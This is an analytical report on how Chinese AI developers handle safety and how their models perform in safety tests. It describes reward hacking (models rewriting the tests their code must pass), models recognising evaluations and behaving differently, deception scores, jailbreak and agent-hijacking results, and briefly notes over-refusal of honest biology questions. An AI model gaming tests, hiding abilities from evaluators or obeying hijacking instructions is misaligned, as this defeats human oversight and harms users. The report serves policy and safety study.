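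Even if Zhipu's motives were mixed, the episode is useful evidence, because outsiders rarely see a Chinese company choose between safety and speed. Zhipu gave up two weeks in a market where rivals release new models every month, and no rule required it to. This was a real sacrifice, though a fairly small one. It is unclear what would have happened if the tests had gone badly. Zhipu announced only how long it would wait, whereas a published threshold would have specified which result would stop the release.

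The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, whose evidence ends before GLM-5.3, already found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The reviewers credited it with some safety research built into its products, some ability to respond to incidents, and some protection against the risks of using its own models internally, but they found no clear governance structure and no whistleblowing channel. They were harshest about its plans for much more advanced AI, describing leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

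### Moonshot sets limits on hacking

Like Zhipu, Moonshot released a powerful model in stages. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised the full parameters by 27 July, according to Scientific American. That gap of ten days is not much shorter than Zhipu's fourteen. If Wagner is right that Zhipu's was the first delay a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified on safety grounds, Moonshot did not present its gap that way. Whether a gap between launch and open release is a safety measure therefore depends on what the developer does during those days and whether it would extend them.

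In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. This matters more than it might at another company because Moonshot signed neither set of promises, so nobody could have accused it of breaking one if it had done nothing.

Moonshot can block requests and close the accounts of people who keep trying, but only when they use K3 on its own servers. The model's size helps, because few amateur hackers could run it at home. Demand for K3 was so heavy that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within three days. But open release lets other companies host the model too, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't copy Moonshot's rules.

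### DeepSeek publishes when somebody asks

DeepSeek's most detailed public safety evaluation appeared in September 2025, in its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek ran the model through public safety benchmarks and more than a thousand questions of its own. It judged the bare model's safety to be moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also found that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, made the model much more likely to give dangerous answers. An extra filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service caught most of these answers.

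The filter does not come with the parameters, so anyone who downloads R1 gets the model that did badly against jailbreaks. DeepSeek advised people who run it themselves to add similar protection. The company also acknowledged in the paper that further training could remove the safeguards, and that better reasoning makes a model's dangerous instructions more practical.

This was a frank disclosure, but it came eight months after DeepSeek released the parameters, and the company added details about safety in response to the journal's reviewers. The evaluation also mainly measured whether the model would answer harmful requests. A dangerous-capability test instead measures how much its answers would help, for instance by checking whether novices with the model get further in a laboratory task than novices without it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove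 the refusals and then draw on any dangerous knowledge the model has.

DeepSeek may have done more safety testing than it has published. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not release the results. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the reported tests cover the frontier risks that critics accuse DeepSeek of ignoring.

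DeepSeek's more recent work concerns reward hacking. Developers train many models by rewarding them for each task they complete, usually as scored by another program. A model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests that its code is supposed to pass. This is a safety problem as well as a nuisance because an agent that can use tools may cheat in ways that affect systems outside the task, as in the break-ins that TC260's latest framework cites. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents.

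DeepSeek would have good reasons to do this work even if it cared nothing about loss of control, because customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its results. So the research is weak evidence about the company's motives. It may still make the models safer, and commercial motives last when political attention moves on. But they cover only dangers that customers notice, and customers don't complain about how much a model knows about viruses.

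The company's leaders rarely appear in public. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, was enthusiastic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was worried mainly about jobs, and said that technology companies should defend the public. His pessimism contrasts with the popular account of China as optimistic about AI, though his remarks were not about weapons or loss of control.

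### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba divides its safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and the company's security department. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were pleasantly surprised by Qwen's results on safety benchmarks, and found Alibaba more open than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They found no published safety framework and no whistleblowing policy at Alibaba. They gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

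Two layers can be a strength if the security department can overrule the model builders. If it can only filter what they hand over, the arrangement protects Alibaba's own service but does little for people who download Qwen. Alibaba has not published a governance structure that would show whether the department has the power to overrule. The answer will matter more if the company achieves its goals. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to "artificial superintelligence" whose last stage is AI that improves itself. Chinese standards officials now list self-improving AI as something to watch.

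In August 2026 ByteDance created a department for AI data and safety. It ranks beside Seed, which builds the company's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Concordia AI's newsletter called it a "new safety department", which sounds like a major commitment from one of China's richest AI developers. The description in TechNode is less impressive. The department grew out of a data team founded in 2023, and its work covers:

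- finding training data
- generating artificial training data
- cleaning data
- setting data standards
- evaluating data quality

None of these tasks is mainly about safety. A company that ignored safety would still do most of them, because better data makes better models. Data cleaning is the partial exception, since staff who remove illegal or harmful text help ByteDance pass the regulator's checks on training data. The same process could remove detailed material on pathogens if staff were told to look for it.

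The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. That background suits content moderation better than testing models for deception or weapons risks. Although the department has "safety" in its name, for now it mostly handles data. But a top-level department has a better chance of being heard than a small team inside Seed would, and ByteDance could add frontier testing to it later.

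### Safety as compliance

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for this record. Alvin Graylin's impression from the Shanghai conference was that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. They follow government rules, which they already find burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

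Graylin was reporting conversations, mostly with people he doesn't name, some of whom had something to gain. Several told him that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, a claim that suits Chinese developers' interests.

But his impression fits how the companies behave. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew features to comply with the rules on humanlike chatbots, which were backed by a regulator. Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, which no regulator backed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, working only from documents, reached a similar view. They wrote that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than any independent leadership on safety.

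Paul Triolo attended the same conference and was more hopeful. In his part of the report, he praises the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported developer, for treating safety as an engineering problem at every stage of a model's life. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo writes mainly about public institutions and Graylin about companies. Ideas may spread from the institutions to the companies, but Triolo's evidence doesn't show that they have.

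Compliance is useful, and an employee who merely follows a good checklist may prevent as many accidents as one who cares deeply about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that binding Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some measures than Western companies. Chinese aviation became very safe largely because airlines followed rules that others had already tested.

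A company that does no more than comply with the rules is only as safe as those rules, and China's rules on frontier risks are thin. Someone inside the company has to notice the dangers that regulators haven't thought of yet. CAICT seems to recognise the problem. It wrote in the foreword to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety governance in industry, that defences were still at an exploratory stage, testing was getting harder, and companies urgently needed a systematic plan of action.

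Graylin's description also doesn't fit everything that has happened since. No regulation required Zhipu to delay GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is hard to explain as compliance. Moonshot's limits on hacking may be another exception, unless officials asked for them privately. Most of these examples involve software and cybersecurity, where the danger is already visible and the victims could include the developers' own customers. There is no comparable example involving biology. The first areas where Chinese companies are going beyond compliance seem to be those where safety also helps their business.

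### What outsiders cannot see

Almost all of this evidence comes from what companies chose to publish. An outsider can't see how many people at DeepSeek work on safety, which tests a model failed before release, or whether a manager ever cancelled a model because of one. Nor can an outsider tell who has the authority to stop a release. (That last problem isn't peculiar to China. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the agreement of its executives.)

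No Chinese institution clearly has the job of finding out what laboratories do about safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skill to examine frontier models, but Triolo found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to companies' models before release. It also builds competing models, so those companies might reasonably object to giving it access.

It is risky to treat a missing document as proof of missing safety work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) recorded answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, but none from DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic. A year later, Anthropic had the highest safety grade of any company in the index and xAI had a failing one, so ranking the companies by whether they answered the survey would have been misleading.

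How much a missing framework should count depends on how often careful companies publish one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learns that it has no published framework. The odds that it is careful become

P(no framework, if careful) ÷ P(no framework, if careless)

The table works through two cases with invented percentages.

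| | Careful developers that publish | Careless developers that publish | Chance that a developer without a framework is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where publishing is normal | 95% | 30% | 7% |
| Where publishing is rare | 30% | 5% | 42% |

The missing document is strong evidence against a company in the first case, but barely changes the starting estimate of 50 percent in the second. American companies are closer to the first case and Chinese companies to the second. Five American companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so even their openness is partly an effort to comply with the law. Chinese companies send their test results to the regulator, which doesn't require them to publish a frontier safety framework, and a company that announces a dangerous result may get into trouble with officials and the public.

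This excuse has limits. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models, so a Chinese developer can evidently publish such material without getting into trouble. The excuse is weakest for Zhipu, which had promised to publish a framework, and it becomes less convincing each year for companies that now have the money and staff to write one.

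Some safeguards also need to be public to work properly. A private threshold can guide a company's engineers, but nobody outside the company would know if managers raised it the week before a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no clear channel through which an engineer at Zhipu could report such a change.

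## How do Chinese models perform in safety tests?

Chinese companies disclose little about their safety work, but outsiders in China, the United States and Britain have tested their models. Most of the results suggest that Chinese models are less capable of causing harm than the best American ones but more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Capability and safeguards

Testers measure a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, which are easy to confuse. Dangerous capability is how much the model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. To measure it, testers might have the model attack a simulated computer network or find the mistake in a biology protocol. The strength of the safeguards is how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. Testers often switch the safeguards off when measuring capability, because they can't judge a model's skill from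 a refusal.

The simplest way to combine the two is

risk = capability × (1 − safeguards)

with both scores between 0 and 1. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Capability | Safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well guarded | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Weaker and poorly guarded | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Strong, after a user removes the safeguards | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The weaker model is almost four times as risky as the stronger one because it seldom refuses. The last row shows why a high refusal rate means less for an open-weight model.

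Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation, also combines capability and safety in the risk index on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The formula above is a simplification, not Concordia's own. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers in several countries. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose 31 percent for cyber attacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control.

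These figures track the riskiest model in each area, not the typical one. They can also rise without safeguards getting worse. In the simple formula, if safeguards stay at 0.5 and capability rises from 0.50 to 0.69, risk rises 38 percent, from 0.25 to 0.345. Something like this seems to have happened, since Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

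Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. In July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of an index can change the numbers even if the models stay the same, so the severalfold rise can't reliably be added to the percentages from 2025 unless the tests and weights are known to be alike.

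### Which models refuse?

Concordia's first report compared families of models from the same developer.

| Family | Developer | Risk index over the year to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI, United States | Low in all four areas |
| Claude | Anthropic, United States | Low in all four areas |
| Grok | xAI, United States | Rose sharply for loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, China | Rose early, then fell for cyber attacks, biology and chemistry |
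| Hunyuan | Tencent, China | Rose steeply for biology |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did best, but among the other developers, nationality didn't reliably predict how well a model did. Three Chinese model families did badly at first and then improved, while one American family got worse.

GPT and Claude were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against 31 kinds of jailbreak. Weak safeguards on biology were common everywhere. When Concordia gave all the models one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, while 35 percent refused fewer than one-fifth. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones but noticeably worse on biology. This matters for China because most of its developers release open weights.

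In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker slips an agent malicious instructions to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because an agent that fails 12 times as often as a very reliable one may still be fairly reliable.

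The jailbreaking result is easier to trust because it matches what DeepSeek reported in *Nature*. But refusal tests can mislead when a company adds a filter to its own service, as DeepSeek does. Anzen Research, which audited Moonshot's Kimi K3, warns that some of its refusal results reflect the hosting company's behaviour as well as the model's. Tests on the developer's website are more relevant to ordinary customers, while tests on the downloaded parameters are more relevant to attackers with their own hardware.

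Results for newer models are more varied. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026, and called its safeguards and security "mixed". The model would help an agent develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But CAISI thought it might be harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. (Blocking more biology questions isn't always better. A sensitive question can come from a medical student, so American models may owe part of their lead to refusing people with honest purposes.)

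In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. This is good evidence that K3 was poorly guarded against this use. The assessment can't show how much better guarded the closed American models were, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

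### What Chinese state testers found

CAICT, the testing body under China's industry ministry, has found plenty of weak models too. In July 2025 it assessed how safely 15 models handled coding. Nine were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the ratings were:

- controllable risk: 1 model
- low risk: 3 models
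- medium risk: 9 models
- high risk: 2 models

An institution with strong reasons to want Chinese AI to succeed rated 11 of the 15 models medium risk or worse. The set included no foreign models, so the ratings don't show whether Chinese models are less safe than American ones.

CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models. It relies on companies to register for testing, and anonymity probably makes them more willing to do so. But anonymity also gives companies less to fear from a bad result, and it prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer product.

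CAICT also found that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent when testers tried to induce it. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only final answers could miss this material.

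In early 2026, CAICT tested AI agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that the agents rarely generated harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this if developers had trained their models for the compulsory tests, which cover what a chatbot tells the public, because a model can learn to avoid writing forbidden text without learning to avoid harmful actions such as deleting someone's files.

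The benchmark that CAICT expanded in February 2026 covers such agents, frontier risks, and AI used in industries such as energy and finance. Its published results in 2025 covered only coding models and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

### How much damage could they do?

The best recent evidence on capability comes from hacking tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, measuring how far it got towards a working exploit. They also had it attack "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

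| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking a month earlier.

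With one complete attack in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, if the attempts were independent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no alarms that mattered, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. That ability could seriously harm a small business, but it is far short of what it would take to bring down a well-defended power grid.

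Testers disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But on hacking, CAISI likened GLM-5.2 to an Anthropic model only four months older. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, citing the Financial Times, reports that UK AISI also put the gap at about four months in some cases, down from six to ten months in 2025. This agreement would be odd if CAISI were simply trying to make Chinese AI look backward.

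Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, that governments should pay more attention to what Chinese models can already do and less to how far behind they are. This seems right for dangers that arise once a model reaches a certain level of capability, since a model that can help somebody make a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere.

DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6 percent, according to a Chinese translation of Remler's report published on the news site Huxiu. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Such tests leave out much of what makes a pathogen hard to produce, including hands-on laboratory skill and access to the right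 materials.

### Yellow lines and red lines

A score of 38.6 percent doesn't tell a developer whether to release a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to provide that link. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line marks an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Together they define three zones:

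- Green: release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it.
- Red: suspend development, release or both until the risk has fallen.

The laboratory sets the lines by considering where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. It then tested 18 models: eight Chinese, nine American and one French.

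| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research that escapes human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Models copying themselves | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most may be yellow |

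No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. It said it needed to study these threats in more detail before claiming more. It also found that safety scores for cyber attacks and manipulation had gradually declined in newer models.

The laboratory tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but not the larger Claude Opus 4, which was already on sale, so its findings don't cover the whole frontier even as of July 2025. It also excluded its own models. This avoided the risk of scoring them generously, but it left one of China's most safety-conscious developers out of the results.

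The cyber result has become outdated fastest. A year after the laboratory found every model below its early-warning line, an open-weight Chinese model completed a simulated attack on a company network. The laboratory has since updated its work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), which adds practical ways to reduce the risks from attackers who exploit a model and from models that get out of control.

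*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit released that month, tested 14 models on frontier risks and found that the best and worst overall scores were only about 13 percentage points apart. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking came first overall but last on manipulation. No model led on more than two of the measures.

The 13-point range in DeepSight's overall scores can be consistent with CAISI's much wider gap of 94 percent against 8, because DeepSight averages several kinds of test. Good results on some tests can hide a serious weakness on another. Attackers can exploit that one weakness, so a developer's worst result is more informative for judging misuse than its overall rank.

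### When a model recognises the test

All these results assume that models behave the same way in a test as they do outside it. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often than usual, or hide an ability that would alarm the testers. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the tests and always refuses in those, and that its normal refusal rate is *q*. The rate that testers measure is then

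*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

If they measure 90 percent, and the model recognised 60 percent of the tests, its normal refusal rate is only 75 percent. It would answer a quarter of dangerous requests in ordinary use, when the test suggested a tenth. (These numbers are also invented.)

Researchers have taken the problem seriously since at least 2025, when Joe Needham and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well frontier models recognize that they are being evaluated, and Anzen Research included it in its audit of Kimi K3.

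The claim that testers in 2026 caught Chinese models recognising that they were being tested lacks a clear primary source and is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if true, it would count against Chinese laboratories only if their models did this more than American ones, or if the companies knew and did nothing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This warning is a reason to develop better tests, but it can't replace test results.

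Deception is a similar problem because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. Concordia therefore uses honesty as an early-warning sign for loss of control. In its 2025 tests, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty, and 30 percent scored below 50. Low scores were too widespread to be a problem specific to Chinese models.

### What the testers want

CAISI has the clearest political instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in them. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American technology abroad, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

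These instructions influence what CAISI measures. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on the model's abilities and on how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English). It did not report whether the model would help with a weapon. Chinese regulators also test for political content, though they want the opposite result. Neither government's test has much to do with frontier risks.

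Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. In an August 2026 essay for Just Security, he proposed standards for trustworthy models and wrote that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. His standards would cover jailbreaks, hijacking and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, so a Chinese model with strong safeguards against every kind of weapons misuse could still fail.

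*Red Lines* also repeats CAISI's finding, published nine months earlier, that DeepSeek agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions, so this shouldn't count as a second measurement. Remler's executive summary applies the figure to DeepSeek-based agents in general, although CAISI's comparison concerned one 2025 model. The introduction to the Huxiu translation calls the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and tells readers to approach it critically. The description fits the report's purpose, but the introduction doesn't address any of its figures.

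Chinese evaluators have interests of their own. CAICT answers to the ministry that promotes the industry it tests, and the Shanghai laboratory competes with some of the developers it assesses. Concordia describes itself as independent, but in November 2026 five of its staff and three people from Zhipu wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Working with a developer may do more for safety than criticising it from outside, but it also gives readers a reason to look for a second opinion when Concordia judges one of Zhipu's GLM models. Concordia also has some reason to find that frontier risks are growing, because it exists to warn about them.

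Results that go against the tester's interest deserve more weight. Concordia's Tse has argued publicly that China takes AI safety seriously, yet Concordia gave its highest scores to two American companies. CAISI works for a government that wants Chinese AI to look unsafe, yet it reported that GLM-5.2 might be more robust than earlier Chinese models. DeepSeek reported that its own model was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that leading Chinese models had weaker safeguards than GPT and Claude in 2025, and weaker evidence that the gap has since narrowed.

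### From the model to the laboratory

To build safeguards, a developer has to write dangerous questions, train the model to refuse them, and check that it still refuses after the next round of training. When a model responds to 94 percent of malicious requests after a common jailbreak, it is reasonable to infer that its developer either did little of this work or released the model knowing that the work hadn't succeeded. A model's inability to write good exploits, however, isn't evidence of how much safety work its developer did. K3 failed to take full control in any of 41 cases, which makes it less dangerous, but Moonshot presumably didn't intend that limitation.

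Poor safeguards don't prove that a developer has a large risk appetite, since it may have lacked staff or decided that users could remove the safeguards anyway. A respectable safety score doesn't prove that a developer thought much about safety either, because a company that trains its model on another model's answers may also copy some of the refusals. The House committee alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

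A change from one version to the next is more informative, because it shows what a company did after it could have known about a problem. Here the record is mixed. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V3.1 as well as R1-0528, an earlier model, and found the earlier one more secure, although V3.1 was more capable. DeepSeek had made its model better at its job without making it safer. (On jailbreaks the decline can't have been large, since R1-0528 already responded to 94 percent of the requests.)

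Zhipu, by contrast, has delayed a model over safety, and criticism from CAISI may have been one of its reasons. CAISI reported on 8 July 2026 that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and five weeks later Zhipu announced a two-week delay of GLM-5.3 to strengthen its safeguards against that use. An independent test of those safeguards, run on the downloaded parameters, would show whether the delay made any difference.

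## Who works on AI safety in China, and do they have influence?

Chinese institutions did much of the testing that showed how weak the safeguards on many Chinese models are. This work comes from a fairly small group of scientists and policy scholars, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. Many have advised the government for years, and some of their ideas have appeared in official texts. But there is little evidence that any of their institutions can stop a company from releasing a model.

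### What each institution does

| Institution | Leading figure | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | Builds models and tests its own and other developers' models |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Policy advice, evaluation standards, talks with foreign experts |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi | Defines frontier risks and tests for them, on behalf of the city of Beijing |
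| Concordia AI | Brian Tse | Tracks Chinese policy and research, tests models, runs forums |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Fu Ying, its main public voice | Speaks for Chinese institutions abroad |

Paul Triolo writes in the conference report by Graylin and colleagues that Shanghai builds the infrastructure for testing frontier models, while the Beijing institutes work out which risks to test for and why.

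The Shanghai laboratory's main tool is OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models. Triolo thinks the laboratory tests well because it also trains large models. Its engineers can see how safety training changes a model's other abilities, or how a benchmark's questions leak into training data. An outsider who only sends prompts to a finished model would probably miss these effects. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading scientists, credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on dangerous capabilities.

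Zeng's institute in Beijing has produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers autonomous agents, robots, AI used in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. Xue's institute at Tsinghua works on international evaluation standards and on ways to grade how mature a developer's precautions are.

Concordia's distinctive role is bringing people together. Concordia AI says its 2024 forum in Shanghai included the heads of the Shanghai laboratory and of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, along with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. A Concordia employee, Kwan Yee Ng, was one of that report's writers.

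### Why China built a network

Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute in November 2023. China launched CnAISDA, a coalition of existing institutions, fifteen months later. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to reconstruct what happened in between.

In June 2024 several Chinese scientists spoke in favour of a national institute at a conference in Beijing, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". A month later the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups then opened new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes.

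Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose a single institution. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body that had little experience of AI, is a less obvious member. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development among the safety specialists.

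Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because Canada, France and India had also built their counterparts to CnAISDA out of existing institutions. Triolo adds that Beijing also governs semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. The design also suits CnAISDA, which mainly talks to foreigners. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one.

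An organisation that tested models would need testers. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, according to Elmgren and colleagues, although an official from China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. (The comparison makes China look emptier than it is, since the member institutions have their own researchers and money. But the network itself seems to have added very little.)

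Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was, because a network of specialists can do the same jobs. The argument is more persuasive for research than for authority. The Shanghai laboratory apparently can't demand to see a company's model before release, and Triolo found little public evidence that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The internet regulator does have the power to block a chatbot, but it isn't clear who is responsible for connecting it with the specialists.

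Even diplomacy has been difficult. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on its Entity List, which restricts trade with it. Americans can still legally talk to BAAI, but they may hesitate to discuss technical work with a blacklisted organisation. Singapore has been more willing to cooperate, and has worked with BAAI on attacking models to find their weaknesses.

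### How much research is there?

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) gives the most careful public count of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. Chinese researchers released nearly 15 a month in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months, for a total of roughly 130.

Concordia counted preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only research on large models and on AI models for science, leaving out many safety papers about smaller models. This keeps the list relevant but makes the growth figure harder to interpret. A researcher who had studied attacks on small image classifiers and switched to chatbots after ChatGPT came out would enter the count without doing any more safety work than before. The rise from 6 to 15 probably reflects both growth in safety work and researchers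 changing subject, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

Alignment, or making a model behave as people intend, was the most popular subject. There was also new work on testing for frontier risks. The Shanghai laboratory had a benchmark of more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm and cyber attacks, and researchers at Tianjin University had one for power-seeking. Few papers tried to explain what goes on inside a large model. Concordia attributes this partly to its own rule, since much of that research uses smaller models.

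Concordia also looked for the groups behind the papers. It took the last two or three people named on each paper, who usually guided the research, and listed every group where at least one of them had three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. Two need a caveat in a list of who works on safety in China, because one belongs to Microsoft and the other, ByteDance, had safety papers that came from researchers based in the United States.

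These figures are more than two years old, and they predate the reasoning models and agents that now cause the most concern. They are still useful for scale. Fifteen papers a month is 180 a year. Stanford's AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023 and attributed 23.2 percent of them to China, which is about 56,000. On that basis frontier safety made up

180 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 0.3%

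of Chinese AI research. The comparison is harsh, because most of the 56,000 papers had nothing to do with large models and so could never have qualified. American frontier safety research would also look small beside all American AI research. I would take the figure only as evidence that this was a small field in a very large one.

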